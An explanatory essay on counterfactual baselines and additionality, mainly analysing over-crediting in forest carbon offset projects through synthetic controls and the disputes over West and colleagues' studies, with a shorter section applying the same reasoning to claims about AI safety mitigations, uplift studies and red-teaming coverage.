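# Counterfactual baselines and additionality in claims that AI safety interventions work

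## What it means to say an intervention made a difference

Saying that a measure worked means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Evaluators call what would have happened the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for the same case, so every such claim relies on a baseline, which is an estimate or comparison group that stands in for it. A result is additional if it would not have occurred without the measure. Carbon markets have relied on additionality for decades, and AI developers now make the same kind of claim about their safety measures.

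Under a mechanism called REDD+, conservation projects earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they keep out of the atmosphere by preventing deforestation. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) explains that the number of credits comes from comparing the forest cover observed at the site with a scenario of deforestation without the project, which is "de facto unobservable". Eighteen of the projects they studied used this method to forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers estimated that prevented deforestation would back about 5.5 million of them.

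In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65% in challenging mental-health conversations with real users. OpenAI observed the updated model's rate of such replies, but not the rate that the earlier GPT-5, released on August 15, would have had with the same users in the same weeks.

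The measured effect depends a good deal on that second figure. When clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, they found 39% fewer undesired replies. On a set of more than 1,000 hard test conversations, OpenAI's automated graders scored the update as 92% compliant and the earlier GPT-5 as 27% compliant, an 89% fall in failures. The reported reduction in poor replies from the same update is therefore 39%, 65% or 89%. The conversations and graders also differ between these comparisons, so the baseline does not explain the whole spread. But the 89% partly reflects how OpenAI chose its test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (a system card is a developer's report on tests of a model at release) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally. An old model will tend to do badly on questions chosen because it struggled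 with them. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, built on work by the statistician Donald Rubin to write the problem down simply. Every unit under study (a patient, a pupil, a plot of land) has two potential outcomes, one if it gets the treatment and one if it gets the alternative. The causal effect is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the standard one.

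For a forest project, let Y be the forest lost with the project and B the forest that would have been lost without it. Then:

- true effect = B − Y
- claimed effect = B̂ − Y

where B̂ is the estimated baseline. (Holland subtracts in the other order; this one makes avoided loss a positive number.) The project's developer can measure Y. It has to supply B̂ from somewhere.

Aldy and Halem (2024), in *The Evolving Role of Greenhouse Gas Emission Offsets in Combating Climate Change*, use the example of a wind farm. If its developer shows that a coal plant would otherwise have been built, the wind farm earns credit for the carbon dioxide the coal plant would have emitted. If the same wind farm would have been built anyway, B equals Y and the true effect is zero, no matter how many credits are sold. Such credits are known in the literature as "paper tons".

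The phrase "without the intervention" is often ambiguous about what is being removed. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) takes the intervention to be the payment: an additional reduction is one that would not have occurred without the offset payment. Many definitions are vaguer. Gillenwater (2012), in *What is Additionality?*, reviewed the climate-policy literature and found that it often refers to what would have happened otherwise without answering the question "otherwise except for what?" One could remove only the revenue that a project expects from its credits, or the whole crediting programme. He points out that these are different baselines, and that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty under which the largest offset scheme developed, never settled which intervention it meant. Holland writes more generally that the effect of a cause is always relative to another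 cause.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how established risk management distinguishes inherent risk, the level before any mitigations, from residual risk, the level after them. The difference between the two is the combined effect of all the safeguards. Measuring the effect of one filter requires a different baseline, the risk without that filter but with every other safeguard still running. This baseline is usually lower than the inherent risk because the other safeguards would have caught some of the same misuse.

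### How a baseline error grows

In a hypothetical example, a conservation project forecasts that loggers would clear 1,000 hectares of a forest without it. They clear 400, so the project gets credit for saving 600. Over the same period, loggers clear 500 hectares of a comparable forest of the same size that has no project. If the project's forest would also have lost exactly 500 hectares without the project, then the project saved 100 hectares, and the other 500 it got credit for would have stayed standing anyway.

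Subtract the true effect from the claimed one and Y drops out: (B̂ − Y) − (B − Y) = B̂ − B. The overstatement in hectares is just the error in the baseline. Better satellites, which measure Y more accurately, do nothing about it. As a share of the true effect, the overstatement is

(B̂ − B) / (B − Y)

which here is 500/100, or 500%.

A forecast at double the true figure is a bad forecast, of course. The more awkward cases involve respectable ones. Keep B at 500 hectares and let the forecast be 550, only 10% too high:

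| Loss with the project (Y) | Hectares saved (B − Y) | Hectares credited (B̂ − Y) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 450 | 12.5% |
| 400 | 100 | 150 | 50% |
| 490 | 10 | 60 | 500% |

The error is 50 hectares in every row, but the true effect in the denominator changes. Dividing the numerator and denominator by B gives the rule of thumb that the relative overstatement equals the percentage error in the baseline divided by the percentage effect of the project. A 10% baseline error overstates the effect by 12.5% for a project that prevents 80% of the expected loss, and by 500% for one that prevents 2%. A project that prevents nothing is still credited with saving 50 hectares.

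The rule also supports some claims. OpenAI's 65% reduction means 35 poor replies for every 100 that the company would have expected from the earlier model. The improvement would vanish if the earlier model would really have produced only 35, but then OpenAI's baseline would have to be nearly three times too high. Larger effects can withstand larger errors in the baseline. One example concerns distillation, in which rivals copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, Anthropic said distillers extract 10 to 100 times less of its Claude models' reasoning than they did before its new safeguards. The earlier level is a crude baseline, since distillers might have lost interest for unrelated reasons. But if extraction would have halved anyway, the safeguards would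 still have cut it five- to fiftyfold.

### Three AI claims and the errors that flatter them

Three kinds of AI safety claim depend on an unobserved figure.

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a stated alternative. The task is usually relevant to something dangerous. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). On computer-based biology problems, it reports accuracy of about 5% for novices with only the internet and over 17% for those who also had LLMs.

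A mitigation, or safeguard, is a measure meant to reduce harm from a model, such as extra training, a filter or a limit on access. Claims about a mitigation's effect are usually given as percentages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The effect can also be negative. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026, and found that some protections had got worse.

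Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the failures before users encounter them. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a test of whether models' refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Claims about coverage, the share of a system's possible failures that testing has found or ruled out, depend on an unobserved figure.

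It would be handy if a suspicious reader could simply look out for baselines that are too high. For safeguards this works, as it does for forests. *Global, robust and comparable digital carbon assets* (2024) warns that overly pessimistic baselines lead to overestimates of a project's benefit, and a developer that overstates the harm to expect without its filter inflates the filter's benefit in just the same way. (Baselines that are too low do damage as well: the same paper notes that they make many projects financially unviable.)

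The subtraction is reversed in an uplift study, where the effect is performance with the model minus performance in the control arm, the group that does not get the model. A larger effect therefore means more risk. Giving the control arm too much help shrinks the difference and hides risk, while giving it too little exaggerates risk. A developer who wants to look safe gains from overstating how bad things would be without the safeguard or without the model, because the first error makes the safeguard seem to do more than it does and the second makes the model seem to do less. With coverage, the developer gains from understating the baseline instead. That baseline is the total number of failures waiting to be found, which is unobserved, and a tester who guesses it too low will think the search is nearly complete.

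How much help a control group should have depends on the question. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that uplift studies of chemical, biological and cyber risks typically compare a model with internet searches, and suggests that for the release of a particular model it could be more useful to compare it with other available models. The second comparison gives marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond tools that people already have. A control group with access to last year's chatbot has too much help for the first comparison and about the right amount for the second. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still fail to compare them systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

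### Unobservable does not mean inestimable

Claims about counterfactuals need not be guesswork, because a good baseline can rest on observed facts about similar cases. Partly for this reason, Gillenwater prefers the word "unobserved" to "counterfactual". Sometimes even those facts are hardly necessary. Capturing and flaring methane from an abandoned, isolated coal mine brings a private company no benefit except the credits, so unless the law requires it, one can be fairly confident that nobody would do it without them.

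Holland describes two general ways round the Fundamental Problem. One, the "scientific solution", is to assume that a unit would respond now as it responded before. For example, someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that the switch caused it, assuming that the lamp would otherwise have stayed off. This approach suits language models better than forests because a developer can keep the old version, give it the same opening message as the new one and compare the replies, repeating the test if they vary. The comparison becomes less reliable as a conversation goes on, since a user who had received a different first reply would have written a different second message. It cannot show how the intervention affected what the user did after the conversation, which is where most of the harm occurs.

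The "statistical solution" gives up on the individual case. Write E for an average over a population. Then

E(B − Y) = E(B) − E(Y)

and the right-hand side does not require anyone to see both outcomes for the same unit. Some units can supply the first average and others the second. What matters is how each unit ends up in its group. If chance decides, the two groups differ only by luck before the treatment starts, and the control group's average is an unbiased estimate of what the treated group would have done without it. The effect on any one person stays unobservable. The average effect does not stay unknown.

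In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody can know how any one person in the internet-only group would have done with an LLM, but the difference between the groups' success rates estimates the average effect of LLM access.

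The researchers defined "the internet alone" by letting the control arm use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube and read discussion forums, but not post questions there. They also blocked email, messaging apps and LLMs. Four of the 76 still reported using AI tools occasionally, which would tend to understate uplift, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

The researchers had to choose that comparison themselves. The trial estimates uplift over a novice with a search engine and nobody to ask, and estimating uplift over a novice with a helpful friend in a laboratory would require a different control arm. An average over participants who were mostly undergraduates also does not settle how much the same models would help a rare, highly motivated person, who may be the one a biosecurity official worries about. These limits narrow the question the trial can answer, but its baseline for that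 question comes from people the researchers observed. REDD+ developers do not choose their sites at random, and many have set their baselines by projecting past deforestation into the future.

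## How forest carbon credits came to overstate avoided deforestation

A developer that wants to sell REDD+ credits first draws a boundary around the forest it will protect. Verra, the world's largest certifier of carbon credits, requires that whole area to be forest on the day the project starts. The rule is sensible, since a project cannot protect trees that have already been cleared, but it makes the baseline harder to set. A forest that is still standing has little past deforestation to extrapolate from. The developer therefore uses the deforestation history of another, usually larger area, called the reference region, which is supposed to face similar pressures.

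Most existing projects have followed one of four rulebooks, which West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) compare in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*. In two of them, the developer forecasts deforestation in the reference region, usually from the average or trend of the previous ten years, and scales it down to the size of the project. Leaving out a discount that one rulebook applies as forest becomes scarce, the calculation is:

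baseline loss = forecast loss in reference region × (project area ÷ reference region area)

Suppose a reference region of 500,000 hectares has been losing 5,000 hectares a year, or 1%, and the project covers 50,000 hectares. At the same rate, the project's baseline is 500 hectares a year. If monitoring shows that the project area lost only 100 hectares in a year, the developer claims the other 400 as avoided deforestation. At 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, that makes 120,000 credits, less a deduction for any clearing the project displaced elsewhere.

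The other two rulebooks are more popular and add a step. The developer maps the risk of deforestation across the reference region, using factors such as slope and distance to roads, and assigns the forecast loss to the riskiest spots first. Only the loss assigned to spots inside the project boundary counts towards the baseline. Several algorithms can draw such a map, and equally valid algorithms can put the losses in quite different places.

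An outside auditor checks the baseline before Verra registers the project. Every one to five years after that, the developer reports how much forest has been lost, an auditor verifies the report, and Verra issues credits that companies and individuals can buy to offset their own emissions. The developer subtracts the measured loss from a baseline it predicted at the start, and under these rules that prediction could stand for ten years. Verra stresses that it issues credits only for verified results and never on a developer's predictions, but this is true only of the forest loss.

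A project's baseline depends heavily on the rulebook used to set it. When West, Bomfim and Haya applied the assumptions of all four rulebooks to four operating projects, the highest baseline for each project was on average more than 14 times the lowest.

### Building a comparison from other forests

A developer sets an ex ante baseline by forecasting deforestation before the project starts. Someone who checks it years later has an advantage, because they can estimate an ex post baseline from what happened to similar forests that had no project. Few forests are similar enough to serve as a comparison on their own, so researchers often use synthetic control, a method that combines several of them.

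They begin with a pool of donor areas, places of roughly the right size where nobody is running a project. An algorithm then gives each donor a weight. The weights cannot be negative and they add up to one. The algorithm chooses them so that the weighted mix resembles the project site before the project began, both in its past deforestation and in characteristics such as slope and distance from towns. Once the project is running, the weights stay fixed and the mix supplies the baseline. If D₁ to Dₙ are the hectares lost in each donor and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, then

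B̂ = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + wₙDₙ

and the estimated effect is B̂ − Y, as before. Here is an invented case with two donors and equal weights, in hectares lost per year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (project running) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Donor B | 12 | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| Half A, half B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Project site | 10 | 12 | 14 | 7 |

Neither donor closely resembles the project site, but the mix of the two matches its forest loss exactly for three years. A developer who extended the trend would forecast a loss of 16 hectares in year 4 and claim to have saved nine hectares. Using the synthetic control, the estimated saving is one hectare. Both donors lost less forest that year, perhaps because beef prices fell, and the project site would probably have lost less for the same reason even without the project.

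A gap of one hectare could easily be luck. To see how large a gap luck can produce, researchers run placebo tests. They treat each donor as if it had a project, build a synthetic control for it from the other donors, and record the gap. These places have no project, so their gaps are noise. If the real project's gap is no bigger than the noise, the researchers cannot distinguish its effect from zero, though the project may still have saved some forest.

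Researchers can also test the method on the years before the project. They choose weights using only the first half of those years, then check whether the weighted mix of comparison sites tracks the project site through the second half.

### A national policy credited to private projects

In *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), West, Börner and colleagues built synthetic controls for 12 projects, drawing most of the comparison areas from Brazil's registry of rural properties. Four projects lost consistently less forest than their synthetic controls. Only at one of them, Maísa, was the difference larger than placebo tests suggested could arise by chance, but the researchers estimated that nearly 40% of the 50,000 credits issued to it might not be additional.

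The baselines were too high mainly because projects based them on past deforestation rates, which could happen without much intent to exaggerate. Brazil used national policies to cut deforestation in the Amazon sharply between 2004 and 2012. A project that began in 2009 and took its baseline from the previous ten years included some years of very high deforestation in the average. Its forest then lost less than forecast, as forests did across the region, and the project could claim credit for the difference. West and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the baselines and the synthetic controls to this general decline. If fires or a change of government had instead raised deforestation across the region, the same rule would have given projects too few credits.

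One project, Suruí, in an indigenous territory, had a baseline below its synthetic control. Its developers had modelled the causes of deforestation with the community's participation instead of extending a historical rate. Loggers and miners invaded the territory anyway, and the site's forest losses were among the largest in the sample. West and colleagues advise caution here because the synthetic control had tracked Suruí poorly before the project. The project's reasonable baseline did not protect the forest, but it did prevent a false claim of success.

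### Where the 94% comes from

The 2023 study by West and colleagues covered Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. Deforestation had not fallen nationally in any of these countries as much as it had in Brazil, so the explanation for Brazil does not apply to them. The researchers also had no property registries to use. For each project, they placed 1,000 circles at random across the country, each the size of the project site. They kept the circles where deforestation in the surrounding 10 kilometres had been within 10% of the project's, and loosened that limit when the combination of circles failed to reproduce the site's history.

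Eight of the 26 sites showed some evidence of reductions beyond their synthetic controls, a finding that Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) quotes in order to dispute it. The more famous result is that about 94% of the credits did not represent real reductions. To get it, the researchers took the 18 projects with enough public data and did the following:

1. They counted any project that failed the placebo test as having saved nothing.
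2. For the rest, they subtracted the forest lost at the project site from the forest lost in its synthetic control.
3. They converted those hectares to credits at the rate implied by the developer's own forecast.
4. They divided the total by the number of credits the developers had forecast up to 2020.

*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, a rebuttal by Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), reproduces the arithmetic for one Peruvian project, number 944 in Verra's registry. The project's developer forecast 5.15 million credits, and West and colleagues put its baseline at 23,685 hectares of deforestation, or about 217 credits per hectare. The synthetic control implied that the project saved 3,457 hectares, so at that rate it had earned about 752,000 credits, 15% of the forecast. Across all 18 projects, the credits earned came to 6.1% of the 89 million forecast.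 According to Mongabay, an environmental news site, 68% of the forecast credits belonged to projects with no significant reduction in deforestation.

The first step is somewhat suspect because it treats an effect that could not be detected as zero. It assigns zero to Colombian project 1566, which accounts for 31 million of the 89 million forecast credits. When Mitchard and colleagues reran the analysis, they found that this site had lost 7,000 hectares less than its synthetic control. At the study's conversion rate, those hectares would add about 2.1 million credits and raise the 6.1% to 8.4%. The rule therefore lowers the figure, but not by much, because the developer's baseline for that site was more than 94,000 hectares.

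The study's regional averages don't have this problem, because they include every project's effect, whether or not it is significant. In the preprint, the Peruvian projects avoided an average of 686 hectares of loss a year, far below their average forecast baseline of 3,661 hectares. The Colombian projects avoided an average of 49 hectares a year, against an average baseline of 2,550 hectares.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, extended the approach to 52 projects in 12 countries. Only a minority of the project units showed statistically significant reductions in deforestation, and 19% of the projects met their reported targets. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that forest preservation backed 13.2% of the credits. These results make it much harder to argue that West and colleagues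 happened to study unusually bad projects. They do less to answer criticisms of West and colleagues' method, because Tang and colleagues also drew donors from randomly placed circles and used the same satellite dataset.

### Are the comparison forests comparable?

Verra, whose credits were at issue, called the West studies "patently unreliable". Much of its case concerns the donor areas. Many were hundreds of kilometres from the project, and two projects had only one donor area each. The researchers matched areas on physical features but not on farming practices or access to markets. *Response to West et al. (2023)*, by the forest carbon company Permian Global, gives the example of project 856, in the mountain forest of Colombia's Pacific side, whose most heavily weighted donor area was 900 kilometres away in the Amazon.

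Mitchard and colleagues found that Project 934, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, is in dense rainforest, but three of its four donors were in savanna woodland. All of the project's land was under a logging concession, while none of the donors' land was. They also point out that the model omits distance to roads, which an earlier review had ranked as the most important driver of deforestation.

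Calyx Global, a firm that rates carbon credits, replies in *The REDD controversy* (2024) that a donor need not look like the project site. If its deforestation has followed the same path as the site's, for whatever reason, it can still predict how much deforestation the site would have had without the project. Mitchard and colleagues' own tables lend this some support. The savanna-heavy donor mix for project 934 passes both of their proposed validation tests with ordinary synthetic control, although it fails both with a modified version of the method.

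But passing a test on past data is weak reassurance here, because the project existed to stop a logging concession from becoming active. Before the project started, the concession was idle, and the forest may well have lost trees as slowly as distant savanna. That similarity doesn't show what would have happened once the loggers arrived. Synthetic control works when the causes of past deforestation continue, and it can miss a new, local threat.

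The validation tests were also too easy. West and colleagues accepted a synthetic control if its total deforestation by the end of the rehearsal period differed from the project site's by less than 0.5% of the site's area. About a third of the sites had lost less than 0.5% of their area by then, so their synthetic controls could be wrong by 100% and still pass. Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. They then removed one filter, which favoured donors with similar deforestation in their surroundings, and the estimated effect changed sign at seven sites. Project 1566 went from losing 7,000 hectares less than its synthetic control to losing 2,500 hectares more.

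I would not trust this method's verdict on an individual project

 on the strength of one run. The total is sturdier, because the swings, large as they are beside the estimated effects, are small beside the baselines. Calyx Global makes the point with project 1900 in Tanzania, which Mitchard and colleagues use to show the synthetic control failing. Before the project, the synthetic control was losing about 18 hectares a year and the site about 7, which is a poor match. The developer's baseline, meanwhile, rose from 21 hectares in 2017 to 547 in 2020.

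The critics' preferred alternative, a reference region near the project, also has problems. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examined the 17 projects that had published maps of their reference regions. Project 958 in Peru had a reference region right outside its boundary, yet reaching a point in that region took 13.8 hours on average, compared with 25.5 hours for the project, and forest covered 78% of the region, compared with 95% of the project. Across the 17 projects, the reference regions were significantly easier to reach and less forested than the project areas, and both traits are associated with more clearing.

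A subtler objection is that developers know about local threats that satellite datasets don't record. If they put projects where they expect trouble, researchers who match on visible features will choose comparison sites that are less threatened than the project sites, and will underestimate what the projects achieved. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. This reasoning comes from the dispute over smoking and lung cancer, in which Cornfield and colleagues showed that a hidden cause would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to explain smokers' ninefold risk.

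For forests, the strongest factor the researchers could observe was travel time to the nearest urban centre. Five of the 23 projects claimed no more than the researchers estimated. A hidden factor as strong as travel time would reconcile another five projects' claims with the estimates. A factor three times as strong would still leave six projects claiming too much, and nobody has identified one that strong. Local knowledge may well justify some developers' claims, but it would have to reflect an implausibly strong factor to justify most of them.

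### The satellite data and the arithmetic

A better satellite does not correct a forecast, but an ex post baseline is itself a satellite measurement, so here the quality of the data matters. West and colleagues used a global map of forest loss whose creators warn against adding up its pixels to measure area. Mitchard and colleagues work out the consequence. Suppose the map detects a share R of real deforestation and wrongly marks a share F of standing forest as cleared. For a site of area A that really lost D hectares, the map shows

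R·D + F·(A − D)

When two sites of the same size are compared, the difference in mapped clearing is (R − F) times the true difference, where R is the share of cleared land the map detects and F is the share of uncleared land it wrongly marks as cleared. Missed clearings and false alarms therefore both shrink a project's apparent effect. With the map's published error rates for wet tropical forest, R is 0.83 and F is 0.002, so the measured effect is about 17% too small. With the rates from a study of drier African woodland, 0.19 and 0.08, it is 89% too small.

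That second figure is a serious problem for any verdict on the African projects, but it matters less for the headline result because those projects made up under 8% of the total forecast credits.

Swinfield and colleagues tested a related industry claim, that global maps detect less deforestation than developers' own maps. Inside 36 project areas they found the reverse. The median loss was 0.26% a year on a European Union map and 0.17% in the developers' certified figures. The difference was no longer significant when they counted only lasting clearance. They could not repeat the check in the reference regions, because developers had not reported deforestation there. West and colleagues used a different map in 2023, but researchers using the European map also find over-crediting, so one dataset cannot be the only source of the finding.

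Mitchard and colleagues also found two mistakes in the arithmetic behind the 94%. West and colleagues had divided by the 89 million credits that developers forecast, when Verra had issued only 65 million. They had also included deforestation from before the projects began in the baselines, which assigned too few credits to each hectare saved. Correcting both mistakes raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. The first correction is clearly right if the aim is to measure what buyers got for their money. Calyx Global responded that the difference between 6% and 10% doesn't matter in practice, and that its own review of almost 70 projects, based on past deforestation near each one, also found many baselines substantially too high. That review is useful evidence because it doesn't rely on synthetic controls or distant donors.

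Neither side can prove its baseline correct. Permian Global objects that West and colleagues never showed synthetic controls to be more accurate than developers' forecasts, and proposes testing both in places without projects, where deforestation without a project can be observed. Swinfield and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind, from simulated landscapes, that supports the ex post methods. In *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (2025), West, Alford-Jones and colleagues cite a check of nine projects' forecasting models against past deforestation, in which the best scored 11.7% out of a possible 100%. They also concede that no single ex post method is definitive.

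### How much too high

The estimates of over-crediting, meaning claims larger than the effect a project caused, vary a good deal:

| Evaluation | What it compares | Amount claimed per unit supported |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, 2023 | Forecast credits, 18 projects | 16.5 |
| The same, corrected by Mitchard and colleagues | Issued credits | 10.2 |
| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | Reported credits | 7.6 |
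| Swinfield and colleagues, 2026 | Certified hectares, 44 projects | 10.7 |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2026 | Certified hectares, 23 projects | 3.9 |

These five estimates are not independent, because Swinfield and colleagues pooled six evaluations, including both West studies and the one by Tang and colleagues, and West is one of their co-authors. Their ratio of 10.7 has a wide 95% interval, from 5.4 to 26.5. A few very large projects account for much of that ratio, which drops to about 4 without the nine biggest issuers. Someone who bought credits in proportion to what was on sale would have got much less avoided deforestation per credit than someone who picked projects at random.

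Swinfield and colleagues also tried to trace where the excess came from. For 17 projects they started with the independent estimate of avoided deforestation and swapped in the developers' ingredients one at a time:

| Step | Median avoided deforestation, % a year |
|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 0.18 |
| Use developers' figures for loss inside the project | 0.20 |
| Replace matched controls with developers' reference regions | 0.64 |
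| Adjust for what developers' own maps would detect there | 0.35 |
| Developers' certified claim | 0.95 |

The choice of reference region adds a lot. The last increase, from 0.35 to 0.95, is what remains after accounting for the other factors, and the researchers attribute it to the forecasting models. The exact split is uncertain because there are only 17 projects and the figure in the fourth row is inferred. Still, the split suggests that replacing the reference regions, as newer crediting rules do, would leave much of the problem in place.

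The evaluations disagree most about individual projects. Verra points out that among the same 12 Brazilian projects, West and colleagues found less deforestation than in the controls at a third, while *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (2022), by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, found it at 92%. The second study matched small patches of forest instead of whole properties. Across 40 projects in nine countries, it found that deforestation fell by 47% (95% interval 24% to 68%). In the pooled results, 36 of the 44 projects also lost less forest than their controls, though only 12 by a statistically significant margin. Three projects had claimed less than they achieved.

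A project can halve deforestation and still sell credits that are mostly for deforestation it did not prevent. In the 2022 study, the matched forests lost about 0.4% a year and the project forests about 0.2%, so the projects prevented a loss of about 0.2 percentage points a year. If a developer had forecast a loss of 1% a year, it would have claimed credit for preventing 0.8 points, and three of every four credits would have represented no avoided deforestation.

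## Why baseline errors tend to favour the claimant

Of the 44 forest projects that Swinfield and colleagues pooled, only three had claimed less than they achieved. If developers' forecasts were merely inaccurate, they should be too low about as often as too high, and anyone who bought credits from many projects would get roughly what they paid for. Fraud could explain such one-sided errors, but they can also arise without it, because sellers of offsets choose whether to take part, often choose how to calculate the baseline, and know better than anyone else what they would have done without the money.

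### Joining when the baseline is generous

Imagine five forest sites, each of which will lose 100 hectares whether or not its owner joins a crediting scheme. A regulator estimates a baseline for each site, with some error:

| Site | Assigned baseline (hectares) | Actual loss | Credited if the owner joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 110 | 100 | 10 |
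| E | 120 | 100 | 20 |

The baselines average 100 hectares, so the regulator is right on average. But only the owners of D and E gain by joining, and their baselines average 115. They enrol, change nothing, and collect credits for 30 hectares of forest loss they did not prevent. An auditor who measured their forest loss perfectly would not detect the error in the baselines.

The same errors keep good projects out. Suppose the owner of site A could save 15 hectares by hiring guards. The site would still lose 85 hectares, more than its baseline of 80, so the owner would earn no credits. The regulator could cut every baseline by 20 hectares to stop D and E from earning credits for doing nothing, but then the owner of C would have to save more than 20 hectares to earn any. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2025) show in *Causal Carbon* that this is a general problem. Strategic enrolment can distort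 the market even when the errors in measuring carbon are small, and there is an inherent trade-off between limiting the distortion and enrolling more projects.

Economists call this self-selection adverse selection. It doesn't account for every worthless credit. If a national policy cut the loss at all five sites to 70 hectares, every owner could claim credits, and most of the over-crediting would come from an error shared by all the sites. Brazil's falling deforestation had roughly this effect. *Adverse selection and emissions offsets* draws a related distinction between sales that indicate adverse selection and sales that reveal aggregate information.

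California's forest offset programme tried to limit what landowners could claim by giving them a standard comparison. Most of its credits go to "improved forest management" projects as soon as they start. The owner counts the carbon standing on the land and subtracts the average amount that would remain over 100 years of logging without the programme. That average can't fall below "common practice", the regulator's figure for the typical carbon stock of similar forests in the region.

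Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, found that these regional averages mixed very different forests. In the Southern Cascades, the regulator combined three zones to set common practice for mixed conifers at 121.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre. The wettest zone averages 150.5 tonnes, so the owner of an average forest there could claim up to 28.7 tonnes per acre, before deductions, for carbon that is typical of the zone. Most of the region's projects are in that zone.

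The researchers recalculated common practice for each project using government survey plots with similar mixes of tree species. By this measure, 29.4% of the credits they analysed were excess (90% interval 20.1% to 37.8%), or 30.0 million of 102.1 million. One project in New Mexico earned 4.4 million credits with common practice set at zero, which made any forest in that region eligible.

Some errors go against the seller, but in California these were much smaller in total than errors in the seller's favour. A few projects received too few credits, including three on the northern California coast, and the model in *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* also produces some cases in which conventional accounting under-credits offsets. The 29.4% leaves out any landowners who would never have logged. It is also weak evidence of motive, because the programme pays upfront partly to attract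 forests with unusually large carbon stores, and such forests would cluster in wet places anyway.

### Choosing the method

A Californian forest owner's baseline had to be legal and financially feasible, but it did not have to describe the logging the owner intended to do. Lower baselines earned more credits. In 89% of the projects, the baseline's 100-year average was within 5% of the lowest figure the rules allowed, and the median gap was zero. Owners with different forests and finances are unlikely to have all planned to log down to the regulator's minimum, which suggests that many chose low baselines to earn more credits.

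Discretion over the method can bias a baseline even if every available method is sound. Suppose the true baseline is 100 hectares and a developer can choose among four unbiased methods, whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 hectares. The highest of the four results will average about 110 hectares, so a developer who always picks it will overstate the baseline by about 10%. The auditor sees only the chosen calculation, which uses a sound method and is done correctly. REDD+ developers had four rulebooks to choose from, and the differences between them were far larger than in this example.

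*Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) quotes a former offset developer who said that people who write the rules forget the "1,000 smart people next door that will try to game them". Sometimes, though, a developer can get a favourable baseline just by leaving something out.

*Evidence of non-additional pig manure offset projects* (Badgley and Chay, April 2026) examined projects in China that capture methane from manure and burn it. To qualify for credits, a project has to show that it would be a poor investment without the credits. Of the 74 projects considered, 49 planned to use the captured gas for energy on the farm but left the savings on energy bills out of their finances. Badgley and Chay added the savings back and checked whether they exceeded the extra income each project claimed to need.

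One project covers eight farms in Guangdong province and expects to earn 423,531 credits a year. According to its paperwork, fertiliser sales would bring in 19.80 million yuan a year, and the project would pay for itself if they were 17.46% higher, a shortfall of 3.46 million yuan a year. Government figures suggest that farms of that size spend about 12.86 million yuan a year on electricity, and the project's generators could supply all of it. If the farms used only a fifth of the new electricity, the savings would still exceed the shortfall.

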